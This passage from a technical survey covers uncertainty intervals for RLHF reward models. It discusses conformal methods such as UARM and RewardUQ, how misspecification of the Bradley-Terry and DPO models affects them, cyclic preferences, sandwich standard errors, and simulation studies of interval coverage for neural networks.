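Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, build the interval into the reward model. Their method, UARM, replaces the single score with a series of estimated quantiles of the rating. The median is the reward, and the quantiles divide the rating scale into K bins that should each hold 1/K of the ratings. For each calibration answer, they find the narrowest block of m adjacent bins, increasing m from 1 until the block contains the human rating, and record that m. The usual conformal rule then picks one value of m, and a new answer's interval is its narrowest block of that many bins. Bins are wide where the model is uncertain, so the interval's width varies with the answer.

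Pan and colleagues present a proof of average coverage that assumes only exchangeability, but the proof also needs each block of bins to contain the smaller blocks, and this condition can fail. Suppose four bins have widths 1, 3, 1.5 and 1.5. The narrowest single bin (m = 1) is the first, but the narrowest pair of adjacent bins (m = 2) is the last two. A rating in the first bin is therefore counted as covered at m = 1 but falls outside the interval for m = 2. Ratings from two opposed camps could produce such a pattern. Reporting every rating whose recorded value would be at most m, as the general conformal method does, restores the guarantee. A second theorem gives coverage for nearly every individual answer in the limit, but it requires an assumption about the network, namely that the estimated quantiles converge to the true ones.

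The experiments used numerical labels from three datasets: helpfulness from HelpSteer, overall score from UltraFeedback and severity of harm from PKU-SafeRLHF. Pan and colleagues held out 20% of each training set for calibration and set α at 0.1. They then ranked the test answers by estimated uncertainty. The table gives the share of variance in the labels (R²) that the model explained for the more certain half.

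| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half chosen at random | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Split conformal | 0.378 | 0.609 | 0.866 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.409 | 0.623 | 0.881 |
| Weighted conformal | 0.438 | 0.646 | 0.883 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.476 | 0.678 | 0.905 |
| Best other baseline | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
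| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM also had the lowest squared error on all three datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its error was 0.013, compared with 0.042 for the next best method. These are good results for picking out reliable scores, but Pan and colleagues report neither the coverage nor the width of the intervals, and readers can't infer either from the table. Ordinary split conformal intervals, for example, have a coverage guarantee as strong as UARM's, but they all have the same width, so they cannot identify a more certain half, and they did little better than random choice.

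### Checking the bounds of a reward model

Numerical ratings give the developer something to compare a score with. Comparisons give only a winner, so *RewardUQ* checks predicted probabilities instead. It covers four methods:

| Method | Source of the spread | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small heads | 20 two-layer heads on frozen features | 32 billion weights |
| Ensemble of low-rank adapters | 8 adapters, each with its own head | 4 billion |
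| Dropout | 20 random masks on a model trained with DPO | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation on frozen features | 32 billion |

The base models were general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models built on Qwen3. The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, also trained it on the Skywork and Tulu 3 sets, and tested it on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons.

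Each method gives an answer a reward r and an uncertainty u, and the interval is r ± βu. The researchers fixed β in advance, at 2 for the small heads and dropout and 0.5 for the Bayesian head. The upper bound on the probability that answer y₁ beats y₂ is σ(highest plausible reward of y₁ − lowest plausible reward of y₂). To check these bounds, they sort the test pairs into bins by upper bound and compute

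bound calibration error = Σ (share of pairs in the bin) × max(observed win rate − average upper bound, 0).

Lower bounds need no separate check, because swapping the two answers turns a lower bound into an upper bound. The ordinary calibration error uses the predicted probability and counts both overestimates and underestimates.

For most configurations, the ordinary error was below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04. The exception was the ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model, whose bound error rose sharply. The researchers also ranked the methods with a score that rewards correct predictions whose two intervals do not overlap and penalises wrong ones. The Bayesian head did best in most settings but did worse than the small heads on UltraFeedback. The choice of base model and its size mattered more than the method, and methods with frozen features gained most from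 starting with a Skywork reward model. The gains from increasing model size shrank as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

### Good averages and wrong intervals

A low bound error is weak evidence about individual intervals. Bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair have zero error, because the measure doesn't penalise width. Narrower bounds can also have zero error. Suppose a model predicts a 60% chance of winning for every pair in a bin, with bounds of 50% and 70%. The true chance is 90% for half of these pairs and 30% for the other half. The average is 60%, so both calibration errors are zero, even though every interval misses the true probability.

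The model in this example does not capture some feature that separates the two halves, perhaps whether the citations are genuine. Binning the pairs by the model's own predictions hides the error because it mixes the two halves. Sorting the pairs by the missing feature would expose the error, but the developer has to know which feature to use.

### One vote per pair

Conformal prediction also works for comparisons, but it produces a set of possible winners. If the better answer wins 75% of the votes on every pair, a set with one answer contains the winner at most 75% of the time. To reach 90%, the set must contain both answers on 60% of the pairs, even if the reward model is perfect. Barber concludes that covering the label is not a meaningful goal when labels are this noisy, and asks whether an interval can cover the probability of the label instead.

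Without assumptions about the distribution, a useful interval for the true probability is impossible. As in the earlier example of a 60% win rate, we cannot tell from one vote per pair whether every pair is evenly matched or the first answer is certain to win half the pairs and lose the rest. In the second case the true probability is always 0 or 1, so an interval guaranteed to cover it in both cases must usually include both 0 and 1. Barber proves that any such interval must also cover the next label, and derives a minimum average length that more comparisons do not reduce. For a 90% interval, this minimum is 0.9 when the true probability is 50% and 0.5 when it is 90%.

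The theorem assumes that no pair repeats, so one reply is to collect several votes per pair and calibrate against vote shares. With 25 votes per pair, the share for two evenly matched answers has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so a 90% interval for the next such pair's share needs a half-width of at least 16 points. Collecting 25 votes for each of 1,000 calibration pairs takes 25,000 votes.

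Another reply is to assume a model of how rewards produce votes. In *Beyond Prediction*, Zheng, Zhou and Zhu (2026) start with a conformal set that misses the label with probability at most γ, where γ < α. They then keep every value of the hidden quantity under which the label would fall outside the set with probability at most γ/α. At the true value, this probability averages at most γ, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds γ/α in at most a fraction α of cases. The kept values therefore include the true one with probability at least 1 − α, on average over examples.

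Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, apply this to the Bradley-Terry model. If the conformal set contains only the first answer, the reward difference d satisfies

d ≥ log((α − γ)/γ).

A conformal set that contains both answers puts no bound on d. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a set with one answer shows only that d is at least 0. Lowering γ to 0.01 raises the bound to 2.2, but the conformal sets then need 99% coverage, so few of them will contain a single answer. Every pair that has a bound has the same one, so it can't help choose among the candidates in best-of-N. If the true choice probabilities differ from the model's by Δ on average, the permitted miss rate grows from α to α(1 + Δ/γ). At γ = 0.05, an average difference of 5 percentage points doubles the permitted miss rate.

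Liu, Xu and colleagues use the bounds to make training more cautious instead of reporting them as intervals. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) also applies conformal prediction during training, to weight the loss.

### When new answers differ from the calibration set

Exchangeability fails when the new answers come from a different language model, or from the same one after further training. If normally distributed errors become 1.5 times as large, an interval meant to cover 90% of ratings covers 73%. Exchangeability also fails when several comparisons come from one prompt, but keeping one comparison per prompt fixes this.

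Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, corrects for a known change in the mix of answers. Each calibration error gets a weight equal to the frequency of that kind of answer in the new data divided by its frequency in the calibration set. In the example with nine ratings, suppose the three largest errors came from long answers, and that long answers now make up two thirds of the data instead of one third. Long answers get a weight of 2 and short ones 0.5. For a new long answer, the weights, including its own, sum to 11. The eight smallest errors carry 7/11 of the weight, or 64%, and all nine carry 82%. The threshold for 80% coverage therefore rises from 1.1 to 1.9.

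In practice the developer has to estimate the weights, and answers that the old model never wrote have no counterpart in the calibration set. Unequal weights also shrink the effective sample. If the logarithms of the weights are normal with variance 5, 1,000 calibration examples carry about as much information as seven equally weighted ones. Weighting assumes, too, that people judge a given answer as they did before.

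Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, needs no weights. After each new label, it adjusts the working miss rate:

next rate = current rate + η × (target rate − 1 if the interval missed, or − 0 if it did not).

With a target of 10% and η = 0.05, a miss lowers the rate by 4.5 points, which widens the next interval, and a success raises it by 0.5 points. Over 1,000 labels, the share of misses stays within about 2 points of the target, whatever the order or source of the data. The method needs a human label after every interval, or at least after a steady sample of them, which is expensive while a language model is training. Its guarantee also covers only the average over time, so a procedure that repeatedly reports the whole scale nine times and then an empty interval once meets the target exactly.

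Pan and colleagues included both methods among their baselines, but they tested on each dataset's own test set, so the comparison does not show how well either works under a shift. They acknowledge that severe shift during policy optimisation may make UARM's intervals unreliable, and leave adaptive calibration to future work.

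## Is there a true reward for the interval to cover?

The classical interval and its correction for many features cover a reward difference, which nobody observes, whereas a conformal interval covers a rating or vote that somebody eventually gives. The reward difference exists only if some assignment of rewards to answers reproduces people's choice probabilities through the Bradley-Terry curve. If no assignment does, the formulas still return an interval, but its centre depends partly on which pairs the developer chose to compare.

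### Where the estimate goes when the model is wrong

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked whether a maximum likelihood estimate still converges under misspecification, and whether its limit has any meaning. It does converge, under conditions much like the classical ones. Let g be the true distribution of the data and f_θ the model's. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood at θ approaches

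E[log f_θ] = E[log g] − KL(g ‖ f_θ),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the expectations are under g. The first term does not contain θ, so maximising the likelihood amounts to minimising the divergence. The estimate converges to the minimiser θ*, the pseudo-true parameter. For comparisons, θ* minimises

Σ q(pair) · KL( true choice probabilities ‖ the model's choice probabilities ),

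where q(pair) is the share of comparisons that the developer spends on that pair. If the model can match every choice probability, all the terms can be zero at once and the shares do not matter. Otherwise the shares determine which errors the fit avoids and which it tolerates.

*Likelihood with an incorrect model* (Breheny, 2025) lists a unique minimiser and an invertible curvature matrix among the theorem's conditions. A fully trained network has no true parameter, and it usually meets neither condition, so it has no pseudo-true parameter either.

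### Why the two information matrices no longer cancel

The expansion behind the classical theorem still works around θ*. Let B be the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood for one comparison, and M the covariance of its gradient. Then √n(θ̂ − θ*) has the limiting covariance

B⁻¹ M B⁻¹,

the same sandwich form as for pairs from one ranking. In a correct model M equals B, and the product collapses to the inverse Fisher information. The equality comes from the fact that probabilities sum to one. Since Σ f_θ(y) = 1 for every θ, differentiating twice gives Σ ∇²f_θ(y) = 0. The second derivative of log f is ∇²f/f minus the outer product of the gradient with itself, so

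M − B = E[ ∇²f_θ / f_θ ].

If the data come from f_θ, the expectation multiplies each term by f_θ, which cancels the denominator, and the sum is zero. If they come from another distribution g, each term is weighted by g/f_θ instead, and the sum need not be zero.

For a linear head the difference has a simple form. Let p be the true probability that the first answer wins and p̂ the probability that the model gives at θ*. Then

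M − B = E[ (p − p̂)(1 − 2p̂) z zᵀ ].

A pair contributes nothing if the model is right about it or gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. Overconfidence makes the contribution positive and the classical interval too narrow, while underconfidence makes the interval too wide.

Replacing B and M by averages over the training pairs corrects the interval's width but leaves its centre unchanged. The new interval contains the pseudo-true reward difference in about 95% of large samples. Breheny cites the statistician David Freedman, who in 2006 saw no clear reason for practitioners to worry about how much an estimate of "the wrong parameter" varies. The correction may also be unnecessary when the model is nearly correct, because its standard errors are then nearly correct already, as *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012) points out.

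### A cycle of three answers

Suppose people compare three answers to one prompt. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The log-odds are 0.85 in each case, so they add up to 2.54 around the cycle. Reward differences around a cycle always add up to zero, so no set of rewards can produce these log-odds.

At the maximum of the likelihood, the model's expected number of wins for each answer equals its actual number. With equal numbers of comparisons, every answer wins half of its contests, so all three get the same reward and the fitted difference between A and B is 0. Now suppose that the A-B pair gets ten comparisons for every one of B-C and C-A. Per twelve comparisons, A wins 7 against B and 0.3 against C. If d is the fitted difference between A and B, then A is ahead of C by d/2, and

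10σ(d) + σ(d/2) = 7.3,

which gives d = 0.71. The table adds the case in which C-A gets the extra comparisons. The half-widths are for 95% sandwich intervals.

| Comparisons A-B : B-C : C-A | Fitted A − B | Implied chance that A beats B | Half-width, 1,200 comparisons | Half-width, 120,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| 10 : 1 : 1 | 0.71 | 67% | 0.13 | 0.013 |
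| 1 : 1 : 10 | −0.36 | 41% | 0.32 | 0.032 |

More data narrow each interval around its own centre. With 1,200 comparisons, the last design typically gives an interval from −0.67 to −0.04, a statistically significant lead for B, even though people prefer A to B 70% of the time. If nobody compared A with B, the fitted difference would be −1.69. A developer could obtain any value between −1.69 and 0.85 by choosing how many times each pair is compared.

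In the equal-count design, the model predicts 50% for every pair, so M equals B and the sandwich interval is identical to the classical one. White derived tests for misspecification from the information matrix, but comparing M with B would not reveal any misspecification here.

### Cycles in measured preferences

Ye and colleagues cite psychological experiments going back to the 1950s as evidence that human preferences are intransitive. Recent measurements mostly concern language models used as judges. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of testable triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on two standard preference datasets.

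These rates do not refute the Bradley-Terry model, because noise alone produces cycles. If the model is correct and A beats B and B beats C with probability 70% each, then A beats C with probability 84%, and single independent votes on the three pairs form a cycle 15.2% of the time. Under the model, the cycle rate can be anything up to 25%, the rate when every vote is a fair coin toss. The cyclic example above would produce a rate of 37%.

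Better evidence comes from fitting models that allow cycles. The general preference model, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on, gives each answer a vector instead of a number. It scores a pair of answers with a function that changes sign when they swap places. In two dimensions, this function multiplies the lengths of the two vectors by the sine of the angle between them. Three vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, then score 0.87 for each step around the circle, which almost exactly reproduces the 70% cycle.

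This flexibility has not helped much on human votes. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models and found that allowing for intransitive preferences barely improved predictions on held-out data. But an Arena score averages over prompts, so cycles among answers to the same prompt could cancel out.

### Annotators with different tastes

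Pooling can create a cycle even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose that a third of annotators rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this old result from social choice theory to repeated judgements by a language model. Its remedy, a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, recovers the separate orderings from the pooled choices.

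Pooled preferences can also violate the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle. Suppose half the annotators judge by a reward that is 4 higher for A than for B and 4 higher for B than for C, while the other half choose at random. In the pooled data, A beats B 74% of the time, B beats C 74% of the time, and A beats C 75% of the time. Bradley-Terry rewards that fit the first two results imply 89% for the third. Those rewards rank A, B and C correctly, but no rewards can match all three probabilities. Adding a rationality factor for each annotator would fix this example, because the annotators differ in how consistently they follow one shared reward. It would not fix the example with three rankings.

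Liu, Shi and Sun conclude that the main statistical problem is deciding what to estimate: an average utility, a subgroup's utility, an individual's utility, or an aggregate robust to disagreement. With a single reward model for everyone, the mix of annotators who labeled the data implicitly determines this choice.

### Near-copies and other effects of context

Bakshi and colleagues found another kind of clear departure from the Bradley-Terry model. The model implies that two language models' results against common opponents determine how often one beats the other. By this calculation, Llama 3 70B should beat Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of votes, but it won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes. The gap in log-odds is about eight times the standard error of the head-to-head result.

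To test this in general, they multiplied the score difference for each pair of models by a factor that depends on how the two are related, set to 1 for unrelated models. The factor was 1.37 for versions of one model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. This is probably because similar answers share most of the features on which tastes differ, which leaves less noise in the comparison. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

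Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that reward models may have the same problem, because some pairs in preference datasets are two samples from one language model and others are answers from different models. If a factor of 1.37 applied, rewards learned from comparisons between unrelated models' answers would understate the log-odds between two samples from the same model by 27%.

The preference between two answers can also depend on which other answers are offered. The same researchers had language-model judges choose among three answers, two of them nearly identical. Adding the near-copy drew votes mostly from the answer it resembled, which shifted the log-odds between that answer and the third by 0.10 when the researchers pooled the prompts (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), and by less within a prompt. A shift of 0.10 changes an even split to 52.5% against 47.5%. Developers who ask annotators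 to rank several answers at once, as InstructGPT's did, could introduce a similar effect.

Finally, the logistic curve may describe the noise badly. Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, study what happens when a learner fits the logistic likelihood to preferences that contain no noise. They combine preferences with information from the samples themselves, and show that the estimate reaches the true parameter if

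E[ sign(Δ) σ(−|Δ|) ∇Δ ] = 0,

where Δ is the true reward difference. This holds for some standard distributions. For a linear head it always fails, because the inner product of the left side with w is the average of |Δ|σ(−|Δ|), which is positive. The likelihood then keeps rising as the scores stretch. A dataset labelled by one very consistent AI judge could come close to this case.

### Rewards that the model cannot express

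People's choices can follow the Bradley-Terry curve perfectly and still leave the model misspecified, if no setting of its weights gives the right rewards. DPO is the best-studied example. It treats

β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

as the reward of answer y to prompt x. Here π_θ is the language model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and β controls how closely the first stays to the second. The standard derivation assumes that π_θ can take any distribution over answers. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, drop this assumption. A model with d weights can express only a d-dimensional surface of rewards, in a space with one dimension for each combination of prompt and answer. They prove that with unlimited data, DPO finds the point on the surface that minimises the weighted divergence in White's theorem, with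 the comparison counts as weights.

Their example has three answers, D, E and F, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and chooses D, E and F with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where the average true reward is 1. Its implicit rewards for D, E and F are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a constant, so the rewards for D and E can only move in opposite directions. The table shows the results for β = 1 with unlimited comparisons.

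| Comparisons | Fitted rewards of D, E and F | Average true reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all D against F | 1, −1, 0 | 0.85 |
| Equal numbers of each pair | −0.43, 0.43, 0 | 1.17 |
| Almost all D against E | −0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.20 |

In the first row, training gets the difference between D and F exactly right but reverses the order of D and E. The policy becomes less likely to give the best answer and ends up worse than it started, even though no noise is left in the data. A reward head can fail in the same way. If its single frozen feature took the values 1, −1 and 0 for the three answers, its fitted rewards would be those in the table.

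The proposed repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustment δ to the reward of each answer. The adjustments may vary only in directions that do not affect the best policy near the starting point. In the example, D and E must have the same adjustment, while F's is free. The true rewards 1, 2 and 0 then equal −0.5, 0.5 and 0 plus adjustments of 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The fit is perfect for every pair, so θ no longer depends on the counts, provided the comparisons connect all three answers.

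Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with both methods and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The experiment did not vary the comparison counts, so it does not directly show that the estimate became less sensitive to them. AuxDPO also does not provide an interval. It uses two adjustments per comparison, so the number of unknowns grows with the data, but the classical theorem requires a fixed number.

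Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, raise a different objection. They argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the starting model does not favour the worse answer too strongly. In their own formula, the best policy's log-odds for the better answer are

starting log-odds + (reward difference)/β.

If these are −3 and 2, the optimum still favours the worse answer. But the implied reward difference is correct regardless of the sum's sign, so a sufficiently flexible policy trained on unlimited Bradley-Terry data would reach the same optimum by either method. The condition, which does not depend on the comparison counts, shows when that optimum is undesirable.

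To show how misspecification affects reward models, Ye and colleagues split the expected regret of the trained policy into the regret at the pseudo-true parameter, a term proportional to the variance of the estimate, and a smaller remainder. More comparisons reduce the last two, but the regret at the pseudo-true parameter stays the same as long as the model and the comparison distribution do.

### The best approximation as a target

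Some statisticians accept all this and still defend the interval. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) recommends treating every model as a best approximation to the truth for a particular distribution of inputs. More data does not shrink the approximation error, but the best approximation is still well defined and can be estimated with a valid standard error. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) separates whether a quantity is defined from whether it is meaningful. It calls a quantity well specified if it does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. By this definition, the reward difference between A and B is well specified when the Bradley-Terry model is correct, but not in the cyclic example.

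Even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, its best-fitting scores can be useful. If every pair of answers is compared equally often, the scores rank the answers by average win rate, because the fit matches each answer's total wins. In the cyclic example, the three answers get equal scores because each wins half of its comparisons.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this defence by defining the target as the Bradley-Terry scores that fit best when every pair of models is equally common. The site samples some pairs more often than others to save votes, so the paper weights each vote by the inverse of its pair's sampling probability, and it reports sandwich intervals. In the cyclic example, this weighting would bring the estimate from the 10:1:1 design back to 0, but with 1,200 comparisons the half-width would be 0.20, compared with 0.16 for equal sampling.

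Stating the distribution of comparisons makes the target unambiguous, but the target still depends on that distribution. Suppose we add an exact copy of C to the cyclic example and again compare all pairs equally often. B now has two opponents that it usually beats, and A has two that usually beat it. The fitted difference between A and B moves from 0 to −0.40, even though nobody's preferences have changed. For a reward model, stating the distribution would require specifying the prompts, the language models that wrote the answers, the rule for pairing answers and the pool of annotators.

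The distribution also affects the standard error. The argument for a linear head on frozen features treated the feature differences as fixed covariates. *Assumption Lean Regression* rejects this under misspecification, because a new sample of pairs has a slightly different best approximation. Abadie, Imbens and Zheng instead target the best approximation for the pairs in the sample. The variance for this target is generally smaller than the sandwich variance. In the equal-count cycle, a vote's variance around the true probability is 0.21 and its average squared distance from the model's prediction is 0.25, so the interval becomes about 8% narrower. A developer can use the narrower interval to describe one dataset, but needs the sandwich to describe the process that produced it. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) shows that the sandwich is a limiting case of the pairs bootstrap.

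### Evidence that would decide the matter

Developers could apply Buja and colleagues' definition to existing data by fitting the same head to two sets of comparisons with different designs, such as pairs from one language model and pairs from two, and comparing the reward differences that the two fits give for the same answers. If one true reward exists and the head can express it, the fits should differ only by sampling error. Because they use separate comparisons, the variance of the gap between them is the sum of their variances. With 1,200 comparisons each, the fits to the two unequal designs in the cyclic example would differ by 1.07, about six standard errors, even though a comparison of M with B can miss such a failure. Splitting the data by annotator group would test for differences in taste in the same way. Agreement between the fits would rule out only the kinds of dependence that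 the developers tested.

Distinguishing cycles from inadequate features requires new labels. Annotators would have to vote many times on all three pairs among three answers to the same prompt. The researcher could then add up the log-odds around the triangle without fitting a reward model. With 25 votes per pair, this sum has a standard error of about 0.76 when preferences are near 70%. A single triangle could therefore reveal a cycle as strong as the example's, whose sum is 2.54, but detecting weaker effects would require averaging over many triangles grouped in advance, for instance by how similar the answers are. If the sums are close to zero but fits to different designs disagree, the features or the network are inadequate, and a better model could remove the disagreement. If the sums are far from zero, no reward model could remove it.

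Even small departures can matter when the dataset is large. For evenly matched pairs, the classical standard error of a reward difference is typically 0.36 with 2,048 features and 62,000 comparisons. If misspecification shifts the centre of a 95% interval by 0.1, the interval still covers the reward difference that annotators' choices imply about 94% of the time. With 4,096 features and 26 million comparisons, the standard error is 0.025, and the same shift reduces coverage to about 2%.

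## Do intervals for neural networks reach their stated coverage?

If a true reward exists and the network can represent it, simulations can test whether a 95% interval contains it 95% of the time. A researcher picks a function to serve as the true reward, generates data from it, trains the network, computes the interval and checks whether it contains the function's true value. The researcher repeats this with fresh data and uses the share of intervals that contain the true value to estimate the coverage. Human comparisons don't allow this test, because nobody knows the true rewards.

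In simulations with up to about ten inputs, several methods come within a few percentage points of their stated coverage, even for networks with more weights than observations. Their coverage falls short mainly because of bias, and most of the methods require retraining the network hundreds of times to produce one set of intervals.

### What a coverage study counts

A confidence interval is meant to contain the function's value at an input, and a prediction interval is meant to contain a new, noisy label. Checking one kind of interval against the other's target gives misleading results. If the standard deviation of the label noise is three times the standard error of the estimate, a 95% confidence interval with exact coverage contains only 46% of new labels. If it is ten times the standard error, the interval contains 15%. More training data lowers this share by shrinking the standard error,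 even though the interval still contains the function's value 95% of the time.

Most studies average coverage over test inputs, so a good result doesn't rule out inputs where the interval often fails.

The number of repetitions limits how precisely coverage can be measured. If the true coverage at one input is 95%, the measured coverage has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points after 100 repetitions and 1.3 points after 300. Adding test inputs to each repetition helps less than one might expect, because a single trained network makes all the predictions and its errors at similar inputs tend to be correlated.

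### Coverage of new labels

*Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2020) was the first large study of coverage for deep learning. It measured how often 95% intervals contained new labels on nine real regression datasets, including house prices and the output of a power plant. The table gives the lowest and highest coverage across the nine datasets, each averaged over 20 splits of the data.

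| Method | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 90% | 96% |
| Gaussian process (a kernel method that gives each prediction a variance) | 89% | 99.9% |
| Variational inference (a distribution for each weight) | 91% | 98% |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 86% | 99% |
| Ensemble of 40 networks | 39% | 92% |
| Dropout | 36% | 92% |
| Dropout, last layer only | 9% | 27% |

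The ensemble's low coverage is less serious than it looks, because its interval left out the noise in the labels. The interval ran from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the 40 networks' predictions, so it measured only how much the networks disagreed. An ensemble whose intervals always contained the true function could have covered just as few labels. Linear regression did well because its formula includes the noise, and on the power plant data its intervals were about four times as wide as the ensemble's. Label coverage therefore shows that ensemble spread makes a poor prediction interval, but not how well it works as a confidence interval.

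The study also tested image classifiers, for which the prediction set is the smallest group of labels whose predicted probabilities add up to 95%. On ordinary handwritten digits, every method's sets contained the right label more than 99% of the time. When Kompa and colleagues rotated the digits or moved them sideways, average coverage fell to between 47% and 75%, depending on the method, because the sets grew too little. For a plain network, the average set grew from 1.03 labels to 1.75 under rotation, while coverage fell to 47%. On small photographs moved sideways, coverage stayed between 92% and 98%.

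### Coverage of a choice probability

A reward model needs an interval for the probability behind a binary choice, which is the target in Meng and Li (2025), in *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models*. Their method trains many networks on random subsets of the data:

1. Draw B subsets of r observations each from the n available, without repeating an observation within a subset.
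2. Train a network on each subset and average the predicted log-odds.
3. For each observation i, compute the covariance Vᵢ, across subsets, between the network's prediction and an indicator that is 1 if the subset includes observation i.
4. Estimate the variance of the average as n(n − 1)/(n − r)² · Σ Vᵢ², minus a correction for using only B subsets.

Vᵢ is large when including observation i tends to move the prediction. The sum of the squared Vᵢ therefore measures how much the average would change with different data, and doesn't require a Fisher information matrix. The interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and the logistic function converts its endpoints to probabilities.

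In the main simulation, the true log-odds were x₁ + 0.25x₂² + 0.1 arctan(0.5x₃ − 0.3), and seven other inputs had no effect. The networks had hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and were overparameterized, with about 9,700 weights for 400 observations. Meng and Li trained 1,400 networks per dataset, repeated the experiment 300 times and averaged coverage over 80 test points. The results below are for subsets of n^0.9 observations, or 220 of the 400.

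| Method | Coverage, n = 400 | Average length | Coverage, n = 700 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampled ensemble | 94.6% | 0.39 | 92.9% | 0.26 |
| Bootstrap | 95.4% | 0.57 | 96.7% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 95.5% | 0.59 | 96.8% | 0.41 |
| Bayesian neural network | 97.8% | 0.68 | 65.7% | 0.31 |
| HulC | 94.8% | 0.71 | 94.9% | 0.67 |

HulC is the simplest of these methods. It splits the data into five or six parts, trains on each part and reports the range of the estimates. If six independent estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that they all err in the same direction, leaving the true value outside the range, is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.

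These results are encouraging for binary outcomes, but the intervals are wide. An interval of length 0.39 could run from 40% to 79% for the chance that the first answer wins. The Bayesian network's coverage fell from 98% to 66% when the sample grew from 400 to 700, which is a reason not to trust a single good result. Meng and Li attribute the network's poor performance to sensitivity to tuning.

### Where the coverage goes

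Meng and Li also varied the number of inputs and the shape of the network. The ranges below cover the subset sizes they tried.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | n | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 and 64 units | 400 | 93.3–94.6% |
| 10 | 128 and 64 units | 400 | 91.7–94.6% |
| 20 | 128 and 64 units | 400 | 87.5–91.9% |
| 20 | 128 and 64 units | 2,000 | 90.9–95.2% |
| 10 | 10, 15, 20 and 30 units | 400 | 90.2–91.0% |
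| 10 | Two layers of 30 units | 700 | 84.5–88.9% |
| 10 | Five layers of 30 units | 700 | 81.9–83.4% |

Increasing the number of inputs from 10 to 20 in these tests lowered coverage by several points, even though the added inputs were pure noise. Recovering most of that coverage took five times as much data. Other successful simulations were also small, with three features in Liu, Lu and Sun and at most 16 inputs in Huang and colleagues. A reward model's feature vector has thousands of entries.

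Meng and Li attribute the low coverage to bias, which moves the centre of the interval away from the true value. With five layers of 30 units, the estimated standard errors were within 4% of the true spread across repetitions, so they don't explain why coverage was still about 82%. A bias of about one standard error at every test point would be enough to produce this shortfall. The number of weights doesn't explain the low coverage either, since the network with hidden layers of 10, 15, 20 and 30 units has only about 1,300 weights, far fewer than the network that did better.

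The training recipe affects the balance between bias and width. At n = 700, training for 300 passes through the data gave coverage of 90.0% and an average length of 0.22, while 700 passes gave 94.5% and 0.29. Randomly switching off half of the hidden units during training, instead of a tenth, reduced coverage from 92.9% to 86.1%. Stronger regularisation narrows the interval by making predictions more stable, but the interval doesn't account for the added bias. Stopping a reward model's training after one pass will probably cause the same problem, although these simulations can't show how large it would be.

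### How many retraining runs an interval needs

The theorem behind the subsampled ensemble requires the number of networks B to grow at least as fast as the number of observations n. Each Vᵢ is an average over only B networks, so it contains random error, and squaring and adding n of them accumulates that error. If v is the variance between networks, the accumulated error adds roughly

(n/B) · r/(n − r) · v

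to the estimated variance. With n = 400 and B = 1,400, this is about 0.35v, which the correction in step 4 removes well. In tests with n = 700, as few as 400 networks were enough. But with 62,000 comparisons, subsets of n^0.9 and 100 networks, the extra term is about 300v, while the variance of interest is at most a third of v. Even after the correction, the remaining random error would be several times larger than the quantity that the developer wants to estimate.

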